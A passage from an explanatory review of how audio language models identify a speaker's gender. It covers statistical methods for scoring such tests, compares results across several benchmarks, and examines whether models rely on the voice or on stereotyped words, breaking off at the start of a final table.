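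Resampling should draw speakers rather than clips. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a study of vocal signs of lung disease, warns that resampling recordings treats repeated measurements of one person as independent, which makes intervals too narrow. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) found the same in tests of speech recognition.

The lung disease study adds two refinements that would suit a gender test. It resamples patients and healthy people separately to preserve the balance between the groups, and a gender test could resample women and men separately for the same reason. When it compares two systems, it also scores both on the same resampled people, so an unusually difficult set of voices affects both scores and its effect largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

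But the bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of speakers. Nine synthetic voices are too few for researchers to learn much about voices in general, no matter how many times they resample them.

### Testing several models at once

When a model is only guessing, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Holtermann and colleagues measured gender detection for seven models, after excluding GPT-4o Audio. If all seven were guessing independently, the chance that at least one would appear to differ from guessing is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

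The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, which would raise Voxtral's from 1% to about 7%. The less severe Holm–Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Gemini Pro's and Llama-Omni's scores are both much further from 50% than Voxtral's, so Voxtral's multiplier is at most five and its adjusted p-value is at most about 5%.

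Holtermann and colleagues used this method for their bias results, and it made one Voxtral result no longer significant. When the model chose between stereotyped adjectives, its choices leaned slightly against the stereotypes, with a p-value of 2.6%. This was the third-largest of eight p-values, so the method multiplied it by three, for an adjusted value of 7.9%.

### What a score below 50% means

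Llama-Omni's 36% is 10.4 standard errors below chance. Clustering can't explain the gap, which would be significant even if the 1,370 clips were worth only 50 independent ones. A coin tosser would practically never score so low, and one-sided answering can't explain it either. That leaves three explanations:

- **Missing answers.** Refusals and unreadable replies may have counted as wrong.
- **Swapped labels.** A mistake in the scoring could turn 64% into 36%. If all models shared the faulty script, though, it would also have turned 99% into 1%, and Gemini Pro scored 99%.
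- **A misleading cue.** A model might respond to some feature of the recordings that happens to run against gender. For example, it might associate loud voices with women in a test where the men speak louder.

The paper's text does not give a cause, but its other results are evidence against a misleading cue being the cause. When the researchers lowered the pitch of the highest voices step by step, models answered "female" less and less often, as they should. Llama-Omni also chose the stereotypically female adjective slightly more often for the highest-pitched eighth of voices (70.2%) than for the lowest-pitched eighth (66.4%), so if it reacts to pitch at all, it does so in the expected direction.

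Missing answers remain the best explanation for the 36%, and two other studies support it. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) tested the same 14-billion-parameter version of Llama-Omni and found that it replied to male and female voices almost identically, with overlap scores of 0.94 to 0.97. A model with a strong reversed cue would probably show larger differences, although that study did not ask it to name the speaker's gender. *HalluAudio* (2026) asked a smaller version what the woman in a recording said, when no woman was speaking. The model replied that it knew of no such recording and asked for more context. This is only one example, but replies like it would count as wrong in a gender test.

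### Why accuracy needs splitting by gender

A model can score near 50% overall by guessing or by giving almost everyone the same answer. Measuring accuracy separately for each gender distinguishes the two.

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) reports both figures for four models that accept text, images, audio and video: Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, Google's Gemma 3n and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. Each was tested on recordings of 120 women and 120 men from Common Voice, a collection of clips lasting 1 to 15 seconds, and the same number of each from Casual Conversations, where people speak for longer. A single prompt asked for the speaker's gender, age and language and a transcript, in a fixed format. Invalid replies and refusals counted as wrong.

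The table gives the accuracy, a, for each gender, with 2a − 1 in brackets. The last column is the average of the two bracketed figures, which equals Youden's J.

| Recordings | Model | Women correct | Men correct | Average adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Voice | Phi | 58.3% (16.7) | 0% (−100) | −41.7 |
| Common Voice | Gemma | 75.0% (50) | 17.5% (−65) | −7.5 |
| Common Voice | Qwen | 90.8% (81.7) | 84.2% (68.3) | 75 |
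| Common Voice | Gemini | 80.0% (60) | 90.0% (80) | 70 |
| Casual Conversations | Phi | 95.0% (90) | 1.7% (−96.7) | −3.3 |
| Casual Conversations | Gemma | 75.0% (50) | 85.0% (70) | 60 |
| Casual Conversations | Qwen | 95.8% (91.7) | 86.7% (73.3) | 82.5 |
| Casual Conversations | Gemini | 100% (100) | 99.2% (98.3) | 99.2 |

The figures in brackets mean little on their own, since a model that always answers "female" scores 100 on women and −100 on men. The averages here are also more reliable than the study's overall accuracies, several of which don't match its results for the two genders. For Phi on Common Voice, the study reports 21.9% overall, but its accuracies for the two genders, 58.3% and 0% on 120 each, average 29.2%.

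On Casual Conversations, Phi answered "female" for 95% of the women and 88% of the men. Its average accuracy of 48.3% is close to that of coin tossing, but it misgendered far more men than the half that a coin would.

On Common Voice, Phi's answers were one-sided in this way, and many were also missing. It labeled 67% of the men female and gave no usable answer for the rest, so it got none of them right. It also gave no usable answer for 40% of the women, which is why its average falls so far below zero. With 0 correct out of 120, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on men runs from 0% to about 3%, while the simple formula gives an interval of zero width.

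A better check for detection is whether a model says "female" more often for women than for men. On Common Voice, Phi said "female" for 58% of women and 67% of men, a difference of 9 points in the wrong direction with a standard error of about 6. Gemma said it for 75% of women and 72% of men. Neither difference is significant, so these clips provide no evidence that either model detects gender. Gemma can detect it in the Casual Conversations recordings, where it scored 60, so failure on one collection does not show that a model lacks the ability altogether.

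Voxtral's 53.5% in Holtermann and colleagues' test may also reflect a bias toward one answer. In Ambilduke and colleagues' benchmark, a Voxtral model was right about 93.4% of female clips and 11.1% of male clips because it answered "female" nearly every time. Those two figures average 52.3%, close to the 53.5%. The two studies may have used different versions of Voxtral, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

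### Separating sensitivity from leaning

Signal detection theory uses two overlapping bell curves and a cut-off to measure sensitivity separately from the lean towards one answer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The lean depends on where the cut-off lies.

Let H be the share of women the model calls female and F the share of men it calls female. The function Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Z(0.5) = 0 and Z(0.975) = 1.96. Then

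d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

and the lean towards "female" is (Z(H) + Z(F))/2. Textbooks usually reverse the sign of the lean and call it the criterion.

If Voxtral answered every clip in Ambilduke and colleagues' test, H is 0.934 and F is 0.889. These convert to z-scores of 1.51 and 1.22, so d′ is 0.29 and the lean is 1.36. With the same sensitivity and no lean, the model would be right about 56% of the time instead of 52%. One-sided answering therefore lowers its accuracy slightly, but its ability to tell the genders apart is weak even after correcting for the lean.

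Qwen and Gemini answered every clip from Common Voice, so the same calculation works for them:

| Model | d′ | Lean towards "female" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 2.33 | 0.16 |
| Gemini | 2.12 | −0.22 |

Both models detect gender well. Qwen leans slightly towards "female" and Gemini slightly towards "male", which is why Qwen does better on women and Gemini on men. The 5-point gap between their adjusted scores has a standard error of about 6 points if the clips are independent, so we can't tell which model is more sensitive.

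Perfect scores need an adjustment because Z(1) is infinite. Gemini got all 120 women right on Casual Conversations, which would make its d′ infinite. A common correction is to add half a clip to each count and one clip to each total, so 120 out of 120 becomes 120.5 out of 121. Gemini's d′ is then about 4.9, but at that level a single mistake changes it noticeably.

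## How well do current audio models name the speaker's gender?

The best audio language models name the speaker's gender correctly on about 95% of clips, or about 90 on the chance-adjusted scale. But models differ widely, and the same model can be almost perfect on one set of recordings and no better than chance on another.

*AudioBench*, a 2024 benchmark, tested gender recognition along with emotion and accent recognition. The tests published in 2026 cover more models and more kinds of speech.

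### Thirteen models on lecture recordings

HearSay, the privacy benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 22,064 clips of real speech and covers eight attributes: age, gender, education, social stratum, income, accent, weight and health. Most of the clips come from videos of public lectures, so they tend to feature practised speakers. An AI agent profiled the speakers to label the clips, and the researchers kept only the details that the agent's sources stated explicitly.

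The prompt tells the model to act as a forensic voice profiler, ignore the words, judge only by qualities such as pitch and timbre, and give its best inference with a short explanation. GPT-4o-mini then compares the reply with the correct label and classifies it as a refusal, a right answer, or a wrong answer. Refusals are scored as wrong answers.

The nine models the paper groups as open-source averaged 92.89% on gender. Seven of them scored between 93.85% (Qwen2.5-Omni) and 96.44% (MERaLiON, from Singapore). MiniCPM-o scored 89.67%, partly because it refused to answer on nearly 5% of clips. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored only 79.07%, even though it almost never refused.

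Google's Gemini 2.5 models varied even more. Flash scored 94.12%, Pro 93.87%, and Flash-Lite, the cheapest version, 71.53%. Flash-Lite never refused, so its low score reflects wrong or unclear answers. Pro's score was lower than the 99% that Holtermann and colleagues found for Gemini Pro on their own clips.

The paper's abstract gives the 92.89% average but omits that it excludes the four closed models. Including the three Gemini models lowers the average to 91.3%, and also adding GPT-4o Audio, which refused on most clips, lowers it to 84.6%.

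Wang and colleagues describe their data as well balanced, so 50% is a reasonable chance level. Correcting for chance lowers the average from 92.89% to 85.8 and gives scores of 92.9 for MERaLiON and 58.1 for Phi-4. They also report that models beat random guessing by 46.4%, which seems to be MERaLiON's accuracy minus 50, without rescaling.

The same nine models scored far higher on gender than on any other attribute. They averaged 42.9% on health, 30.5% on age, 25.9% on accent and 14.5% on education, although these questions have different numbers of possible answers and so different chance levels.

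### What guessing scores on macro-F1

*SEA-SPEECHBENCH* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on languages spoken in Southeast Asia. Its gender task has 13,599 clips from 16 speech collections and uses the gender labels that came with each collection. Software looks for a gender word in the model's reply, and the paper reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy.

The F1 score for women is twice the number of women's clips the model labels female, divided by the number of clips it labels female plus the number of women's clips in the test. The F1 score for men is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

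Guessing has no single score on this metric. Take a test with 50 women and 50 men:

- A coin tosser calls about 25 of the women female, and 50 clips female in total. Its F1 for women is 2 × 25/(50 + 50) = 0.5. Its F1 for men is the same, so its macro-F1 is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.
- A model that always answers "female" has an F1 of 2 × 50/(100 + 50) = 0.67 for women and 0 for men. Its macro-F1 is 33.

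Both have an accuracy of 50%, and neither detects gender. SeaLLMs-Audio scored exactly 33.33 on an Indonesian collection when the researchers asked in Indonesian, the score it would get by giving the same answer every time.

When a test has more speakers of one gender than the other, the score for always naming the same gender can be lower or higher than on a balanced test. The paper's balance statistics suggest that the most uneven of the 16 collections has a split of about 37 to 63, where always naming the rarer gender would score 27. An average far below that, such as 11.5 for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3n, suggests that many replies contained no usable answer.

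If the test is balanced and the model answers every clip, macro-F1 equals (4a − g²)/(4 − g²), where a is accuracy and g is the gap between the model's accuracy on women and on men. This is never higher than a, so doubling macro-F1 in percent and subtracting 100 gives a lower bound on the chance-adjusted score. The bound is close to the true score when g is small.

Five models did well with English prompts. The two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni averaged 95.8 and 94.8, Kimi-Audio 92.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash 92.5 and Qwen2-Audio 91.9. Newer models weren't always better. The larger version of Qwen2.5-Omni came sixth at 65.0, 27 points below its predecessor, Qwen2-Audio, which dates from 2024. Seven of the 15 models averaged below 50.

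### The results side by side

In *OmniTag-LLM*, Farhadipour, Verdini and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 8,000 European Parliament recordings in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Ambilduke and colleagues tested eight models on synthetic voices, and the models averaged 95.2% for female voices and 83.2% for male voices. Voxtral probably lowered the male average, because it labelled nearly every voice female.

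In *MERaLiON-GR*, the MERaLiON Team (2026) compared MERaLiON-2, a general audio language model, with a classifier built only to recognise gender. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) trained another such classifier to study what voices reveal about speakers.

| Recordings | Gender label | Metric | Model | Raw score | Chance-adjusted score |
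| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HearSay lectures | Biographies and public records | Accuracy | MERaLiON | 96.4 | 92.9 |
| HearSay lectures | Biographies and public records | Accuracy | Average of nine models | 92.9 | 85.8 |
| HearSay lectures | Biographies and public records | Accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 | 88.2 |
| HearSay lectures | Biographies and public records | Accuracy | Phi-4 | 79.1 | 58.1 |
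| HearSay lectures | Biographies and public records | Accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71.5 | 43.1 |
| European Parliament | Dataset annotation | Accuracy | Qwen3-Omni | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| European Parliament | Dataset annotation | Accuracy | Gemma 4 12B | 60.7 | 21.4 |
| 16 Southeast Asian collections | Dataset annotation | Macro-F1 | Qwen3-Omni | 95.8 | 91.6 |
| 16 Southeast Asian collections | Dataset annotation | Macro-F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 85.1 |
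| 16 Southeast Asian collections | Dataset annotation | Macro-F1 | MERaLiON-2 | 57.5 | 15.0 |
| Synthetic voices | Intended gender | Balanced accuracy | Average of eight models | 89.2 | 78.4 |
| FLEURS, English | Dataset annotation | Accuracy | MERaLiON-2 | 49.6 | −0.8 |
| FLEURS, English | Dataset annotation | Accuracy | Dedicated classifier | 100 | 100 |
| IEMOCAP | Dataset annotation | Accuracy | MERaLiON-2 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
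| IEMOCAP | Dataset annotation | Accuracy | Dedicated classifier | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| VoxCeleb2 | Dataset annotation | Accuracy | Dedicated classifier | 99 | 98 |

The last column doubles the raw score and subtracts 100, which is correct only if the test has as many clips of men as of women. This is least certain for the parliamentary speech, because Farhadipour and colleagues don't state how many of the speakers are women. If about 60% of the clips were of men, Gemma 4 could get its adjusted score of 21.4 by always answering "male".

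Four models appear in three of these tests:

| Model | HearSay (accuracy) | European Parliament (accuracy) | Southeast Asian collections (macro-F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Omni | 96.4 | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 95.1 | 80.8 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 93.9 | 88.2 | 65.0 |
| Phi-4 | 79.1 | 63.2 | 49.4 |

Only Qwen3-Omni performs consistently across datasets, though HearSay tested a different version of it. Qwen2.5-Omni scores nearly as well as Qwen3-Omni on HearSay but 31 points lower on the Southeast Asian recordings.

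Comparisons between open-source and proprietary models are just as unreliable. On HearSay, the nine open-source models did better on average than the three Gemini models. But on *VoiceGiraffe* (2026), a benchmark of very long recordings, leading proprietary models averaged 92.5% on gender, and open-source models were 48.4 points lower. The *VoiceGiraffe* scores come from a set-up that works through captions of the audio, so a model that leaves the speaker's gender out of its captions could fail even if it would answer a direct question correctly.

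Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score higher. MOSS-Audio, whose technical report appeared in June 2026, averaged 94.5% on the parliamentary speech, about the same as Qwen3-Omni.

### One model, 97% and 50%

The MERaLiON Team reported the sharpest contrast. MERaLiON-2 scored 97.21% on IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional dialogues performed by actors, but only 49.61% on the English part of FLEURS, in which people read sentences aloud. The dedicated classifier scored 98.90% on the IEMOCAP data and 100% on the FLEURS data.

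The researchers attribute the model's generally weaker results to its lack of training for this task. That doesn't explain why it did so well on IEMOCAP, and they don't investigate the difference. Their other results and those of Liao and colleagues can help narrow down the cause.

The FLEURS clips contain enough information to identify the speaker's gender, since the dedicated classifier made no mistakes on them. Other audio language models can use that information too. On the English FLEURS clips in Liao and colleagues' test, Qwen2-Audio had a macro-F1 of 99.3, Kimi-Audio 98.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.5. MERaLiON-2 in particular may still have trouble with read speech. In the MERaLiON Team's test, it averaged 79% on the four collections of emotional speech and 56% on the other eleven, which consist mostly of read sentences.

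The researchers used the same prompt throughout, asking for "Female" or "Male" and nothing else, so the prompt alone can't explain the gap between two collections. Liao and colleagues worded their questions differently, and the same model still scored only 59.6 on English FLEURS.

When the researchers gave MERaLiON-2 the classifier's prediction along with the audio, its accuracy on English FLEURS rose from 49.61% to 97.31%. The model can therefore produce both answers in a form that the scoring accepts.

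The 49.61% accuracy is consistent with a model naming the same gender for nearly every clip. This could also explain MERaLiON-2's 36.08% on Vietnamese clips from Common Voice, if the gender it kept naming made up 36% of the speakers. Separate accuracies for women and men would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

One result suggests that MERaLiON-2 extracts more information about the speaker's gender than it uses in its answers. On a collection of scripted Malay speech, MERaLiON-2 alone got 57.1% and the classifier got 93.2%, but MERaLiON-2 with the classifier's verdict got 98.3%. To beat the classifier, it must have corrected some of the wrong verdicts, most likely using information in the audio. This makes it more likely that the model fails at turning information about the voice into an answer.

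Models may have already encountered IEMOCAP recordings in training, which could have raised the IEMOCAP score. *AudioBench* had already used these recordings in its gender task, so developers had a reason to prepare their models for them. Liao and colleagues warn that it is hard to rule out that a model has seen the test material, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

MERaLiON-2 scores 97% on IEMOCAP but 50% on English FLEURS, so a researcher who used only one of these tests would conclude either that it detects gender almost perfectly or that it can't detect gender at all. The high score is more informative, because a model can't get 97% on a reasonably balanced test without detecting gender in those recordings, unless the test data leaked or the words gave the answer away. The 50% score shows only that this combination of model, prompt, recordings and scoring failed.

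### How the question changes the score

Liao and colleagues asked each question about the same clips in both English and the language of the recording, so any difference in score comes from the prompt or from how the software parsed the reply. On one set of Tamil recordings, Qwen2-Audio scored 99.1 with English prompts and 27.8 with Tamil ones. On Khmer recordings, switching from English to Khmer prompts lowered Kimi-Audio's score from 99.7 to 24.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 98.9 to 39.0.

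With English prompts, Qwen3-Omni averaged 95.8 across all 16 collections and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 92.5. With local-language prompts, Qwen3-Omni's average dropped to 65.4, well below Gemini's 82.5.

Poor understanding of the prompt may not fully explain these results. The researchers asked the small version of MERaLiON-2 to translate prompts for a related task, guessing age, from four languages and explain what they required. It translated and explained them all correctly, but still did worse at the task with those prompts than with English ones.

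Asking for several things at once may also lower the score. Farhadipour and colleagues asked models for one structured reply containing a transcript, the speaker's emotion, gender and language, and any names mentioned. They counted the gender answer as wrong if the software couldn't read the reply. Nvidia's Nemotron-Omni averaged 72.9% on gender in this test. What appears to be the same model scored 96.4% when Al Ali and colleagues asked about gender directly, although on different recordings.

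Farhadipour and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni further on this kind of structured reply, using gender labels from an automatic classifier. Its accuracy rose from 94.9% to 96.3% on the five languages, but fell from 93.9% to 88.5% on Dutch, which the training didn't include.

### What dedicated classifiers can do

Dedicated classifiers show how much gender information the recordings contain. Rahman and colleagues used an existing network to turn each clip into 192 numbers describing the voice, then trained a small classifier to predict gender from them. They trained it on about 1.1 million clips from 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. The classifier was 99% accurate on 36,237 clips from 118 other speakers.

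The test isn't balanced by gender. According to the paper, a guesser that names each gender as often as it occurs would get 55%, which implies a split of about two to one. Using 55% as the chance level gives an adjusted score of (99 − 55)/(100 − 55), or 98, the same as using 50%. The test has so few speakers that if the classifier always got one of them wrong, it would typically lose almost a full point.

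The same classifier did much worse on voices that anonymisation software had altered. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 80%, depending on the software. Rahman and colleagues had trained it only on unaltered speech, so a classifier trained on altered voices might do better.

Other dedicated classifiers do not consistently reach 99%. The MERaLiON Team's classifier averaged 97.1% over 15 collections, compared with 62.3% for MERaLiON-2, but its scores ranged from 87.2% to 100%. It scored between 90.9% and 94.7% on two-second pieces of everyday speech from Singapore. In *Emilia2* (2026), a paper on a large speech dataset, two classifiers scored 93.6% and 93.8% on FLEURS recordings in nine languages. The first needs only about 1.5 milliseconds for each second of audio, so a dedicated classifier is usually more practical than an audio language model for sorting recordings by gender.

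When unrelated systems all reach about the same score, the test may be what limits them. On a Thai collection of emotional speech, Kimi-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash had macro-F1 scores between 87.0 and 87.7, and the MERaLiON Team's classifier had an accuracy of 87.2%. On Vietnam-Celeb, a collection of Vietnamese celebrity speech, the same three models scored only 69 to 72, although each averages over 90 across the benchmark. Wrong labels or unclear recordings seem a more likely cause than three models failing to the same degree. Researchers could check by listening to the clips where every system disagrees with the label.

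## Does the model hear the voice or guess from the words?

A model can beat chance on gender without using the sound of the voice. Suppose a test has one recording each from 100 women and 100 men. If 70 of the women talk about topics that the model associates with women, and 70 of the men talk about topics it associates with men, a model that guesses from topic alone will get 140 of the 200 recordings right. That is an accuracy of 70% and a chance-adjusted score of 40. Some speakers also reveal their gender in what they say, for example with the phrase "as a mother".

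In ordinary recordings the words and the sound usually agree, since sad people tend to say sad things. A model that transcribed the speech internally and reasoned from the text could therefore score as well as one that used the sound. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing whether audio models rely on sound, raises this objection to speech benchmarks in general. For gender, words alone are unlikely to produce the 95% accuracy of the best models, but they could easily account for much of a score of 60% or 70%.

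Researchers use four kinds of control to separate the voice from the words:

| Control | What the model receives | Expected result if it uses only the words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched sentences | The same words in a male and a female voice | 50% accuracy |
| Transcript only | The words without the voice | Same accuracy as with audio |
| Silent audio | Neither words nor voice | Its default answer |
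| Conflicting words | Words that suggest one gender in a voice of the other | Accuracy close to 0% |

Holtermann and colleagues used matched sentences, which stop the words from raising a model's score, so Gemini Pro's 99% in their test must come from the sound. The words can still lower a score, because a model that can tell voices apart may give the wrong answer when the topic suggests the other gender.

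### Transcripts and silence

In HearSay's lecture recordings, men and women say different things, so the benchmark needs another way to rule out that models are guessing from the words. Wang and colleagues gave models automatic transcripts of the clips and asked them to infer each attribute from the text alone. The best scores from transcripts fell well below both the best scores from audio and the random-guessing baseline. The researchers conclude that the models' success comes solely from the voice.

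But a model that answers every question would score far below chance only if the speakers' words systematically suggested the wrong gender, which is implausible for ordinary lectures.

Abstention is a more likely cause of the low scores, because HearSay scores refusals as wrong and its judge counts "I cannot determine" as a refusal. The scores may therefore mainly reflect models declining to infer personal attributes from a few lines of text. That would weaken the control, because a model that won't guess from a transcript may still use the words when it also hears the voice.

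Requiring an answer of "male" or "female" would fix this, as would reporting coverage together with accuracy when answering. If models were right about half the time on the transcripts they answered, the words would contain little they could use to tell the speaker's gender.

Wang and colleagues also played models empty audio many times and recorded how often each model gave each answer, which they call the blind bias rate. They compared this with how often the model gave the same answer for real clips. If the two rates are nearly equal, they suspect that the model is repeating a default answer and ignoring the audio. By this measure, Qwen3-Omni-Flash and MiniCPM-o use the audio to correct their defaults, while MERaLiON and Kimi-Audio stay close to theirs.

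Yet MERaLiON and Kimi-Audio both got over 95% on gender in the same benchmark, so both must be using the audio to answer that question. The comparison measures only the overall share of each answer, not whether each answer matches its clip. A model that answers "male" for half of the silent clips and half of the real ones shows no change, even if every answer about a real clip is correct. Silent clips can reveal a model's bias towards one answer, but they can't show whether it relies on voice or words, because they contain neither.

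### When the topic contradicts the voice

Liu and colleagues tested this most directly, by having male and female voices read passages on stereotyped topics. A language model wrote first-person passages, some neutral and some about jobs and activities linked to men or women in existing bias tests and labour statistics. The passages contain no gendered words, not even Spanish adjectives whose endings would reveal the speaker's gender. Other language models rated how stereotyped each passage was, and the researchers kept the strongest examples. A volunteer with near-native fluency in all three languages then checked them.

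The final set has ten masculine, ten neutral and ten feminine passages in each of English, Spanish and Mandarin. In each language, one male and one female synthetic voice read every passage, which gives 180 clips in total. The English passages are about 65 words long.

Speech synthesisers can adjust their delivery to the text, so a voice might sound slightly more feminine when reading about a nursery. The researchers checked for this by comparing pitch, the output of two gender classifiers and a combined measure of femininity across topics. Only one measure, in Spanish, differed significantly. The differences were far too small to explain the results, at most 0.007 on a scale where the male and female voices were about 13 apart.

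The prompt, in the language of the clip, told each model to listen to the speaker's voice and say whether it sounded like a man or a woman. The researchers left out replies that contained neither answer or both. The table shows how often the remaining answers were wrong:

| Model | Topic fits voice | Neutral topic | Conflict, English | Conflict, Spanish | Conflict, Mandarin | Odds ratio per topic step |
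| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% | 24.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% | 1.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 3.4 |

OpenAI's gpt-audio gave a usable answer for 169 of the 180 clips. Across the three languages, it misgendered the speaker in 90% of the clips where a man spoke on a feminine topic or a woman spoke on a masculine one. In English, it misgendered the speaker in all such clips.

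Its accuracy is therefore 98% when the topic fits the voice, 71% when the topic is neutral and 10% when the two conflict. The chance-adjusted scores are 96, 42 and −80. On an even mix of fitting and conflicting clips, its accuracy would be (98 + 10)/2 = 54%, or 8 after adjusting for chance.

That 54% is almost the same as Voxtral's 53.5% in the test by Holtermann and colleagues. The topic predicts gpt-audio's answers very well, but a researcher who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the model answers nearly at random. Topic is less likely to explain Voxtral's score, because its test used everyday speech without specialised content.

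### How much the voice still matters

Liu and colleagues write that every model decides gender "from the content, not the voice". Their reported error rates support this for gpt-audio but not for most of the other models.

To compare the influences of voice and topic, let A be a model's accuracy when the topic fits the voice, and C its accuracy when they conflict. Suppose for simplicity that the model does equally well on male and female voices. On feminine topics, it answers "female" for A per cent of female voices and 100 − C per cent of male voices. Changing the voice from male to female therefore raises the share of "female" answers by A + C − 100 percentage points.

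For a female voice, the model answers "female" on A per cent of feminine topics and C per cent of masculine ones, so changing the topic makes a difference of A − C points. Without the simplifying assumption, both formulas still give the average effects as long as each combination of voice and topic has the same number of clips. The effect of the voice also equals the chance-adjusted score on an even mix of fitting and conflicting clips.

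The next table uses the researchers' reported conflict error of 90% for gpt-audio and a simple average over the three languages for the other models.

| Model | Accuracy on an even mix | Effect of changing the voice | Effect of changing the topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-audio | 54% | 8 points | 88 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 79% | 58 points | 42 points |
| GLM-4-Voice | 53% | 6 points | 22 points |
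| Kimi-Audio | 91% | 82 points | 18 points |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 84% | 67 points | 27 points |

The voice matters more than the topic for three of the five models. The topic still clearly affects all three, which is a fault because the researchers told the models to judge the voice. Neither has much effect on GLM-4-Voice. Even on the neutral clips, where the topic gave no misleading hint, it was wrong 48% of the time, which is close to guessing.

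The odds ratios lead to a different conclusion from the error rates. The odds of a "female" answer are the share of "female" answers divided by the share of "male" ones. An odds ratio of 21.9 means that, with the voice unchanged, these odds are multiplied by 21.9 when the topic changes from masculine to neutral, and again when it changes from neutral to feminine. For example, if the odds are 1 to 22 for a masculine topic, about 4% of answers are "female". That share rises to about 50% for a neutral topic and 96% for a feminine one.

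By this measure, Gemini depends on the topic slightly more than gpt-audio does, although it made less than half as many errors on conflicting clips. This is because odds ratios weight changes near 0% and 100% heavily. An increase from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 25, roughly as much as an increase from 17% to 83%. Gemini rarely makes errors when the topic fits or is neutral, so even a moderate number of errors on conflicting clips produces a large ratio. The large ratio is good evidence that the topic affects Gemini's answers, but it doesn't show how many speakers Gemini misgenders.

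Liu and colleagues also argue that the low error rates on fitting clips show that models have the acoustic evidence and override it. That doesn't follow, because a model that used only the topic would get all the fitting clips right. The neutral clips are better evidence, and gpt-audio was right 71% of the time on those, so it does seem to pick up something from the voice.

Signal detection theory offers a plausible explanation of how this can occur alongside a 90% error rate. If errors on the neutral clips are equally common for both genders, the model's sensitivity to the voice (d′) is about 1.1 on those clips. On feminine topics, gpt-audio would answer "female" for 98% of female voices and 90% of male ones, so its d′ would be about 0.8, with a bias of 1.7 standard deviations towards "female". The topic would then mostly shift the cut-off between the two answers, while the model's weak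 sensitivity to the voice would stay roughly the same. These estimates are rough because there are so few clips.

### Pronouns and the models' own voices

The topic also affects which gender the models assign when nobody asks about gender directly. Liu and colleagues had the models summarise each passage in one sentence and refer to the speaker as "he" or "she". Among gpt-audio's summaries with a gendered pronoun, the share using "she" was 8% on masculine topics, 22% on neutral ones and 52% on feminine ones. For Step-Audio-2-mini the shares were 26%, 58% and 86%.

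A model that follows the voice in one task may not do so in another. Kimi-Audio made no errors on conflicting clips in English or Spanish when asked for the speaker's gender. But in its summaries it used "she" 76% of the time on masculine topics, 88% on neutral ones and 85% on feminine ones. Half of the voices are male, so on neutral topics it must have called at least 76% of the male speakers "she".

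Gemini's summaries depended on the topic more than its direct answers did. For male voices, the share of "she" in its summaries was 81 percentage points higher on feminine topics than on masculine ones. Part of this may come from the service that transcribed Gemini's spoken replies. The Mandarin words for "he" and "she" sound the same, so the sound of the word didn't determine which character the service wrote.

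The researchers also measured whether the models' output voices became more feminine or masculine depending on the topic, and found no consistent change. Three of the five models can produce only one voice, and the researchers kept the voice setting constant for the other two, so this result provides little evidence about how any of the models treats the speaker.

### How far the results apply

The test has only six voices, one per gender in each language. This mainly weakens the evidence about the effect of the voice, since different voices might give different results. The evidence about the effect of the topic is more reliable because each voice reads all the passages in its language, so its peculiarities can't explain why the answers change from one topic to another.

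Each language also has only about 20 conflicting clips, so Kimi-Audio's perfect record in English is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%, even if the clips are independent.

The passages are a bigger obstacle to applying the results to everyday use. A language model wrote them, other language models picked the most stereotyped ones, and one person checked the selection. Language models may share associations that human writers don't, so these passages could be unusually effective at misleading them. Most people also don't spend 65 words on a strongly stereotyped topic when they talk to an assistant. The 90% error rate for gpt-audio comes from a deliberately hard case. Its 29% error rate on neutral topics is probably closer to what an ordinary speaker would experience, although that figure also comes from six synthetic voices.

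### When speakers describe themselves

In *DEAF*, some speakers say things about themselves that don't fit their voices. Xiong and colleagues had four synthetic voices (a young man, a young woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman) read sentences that suggest a gender, an age or both. Some cues are explicit, such as "As a retired grandmother", and others are implied. Models answered open questions about how the speaker sounded. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, then judged whether each reply matched the voice, the misleading cue or neither.

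The benchmark varies whether the misleading cue is in the spoken words, the written prompt or both. A misleading prompt for a male voice might read "The female speaker is sharing her thoughts", followed by the question. The table gives accuracy on the speaker-identity questions and omits GPT-4o Audio, whose near-zero scores raise the separate problem of how to count refusals.

| Model | Spoken words contradict voice | Prompt contradicts voice | Both contradict voice |
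| --- | --- | --- | --- |
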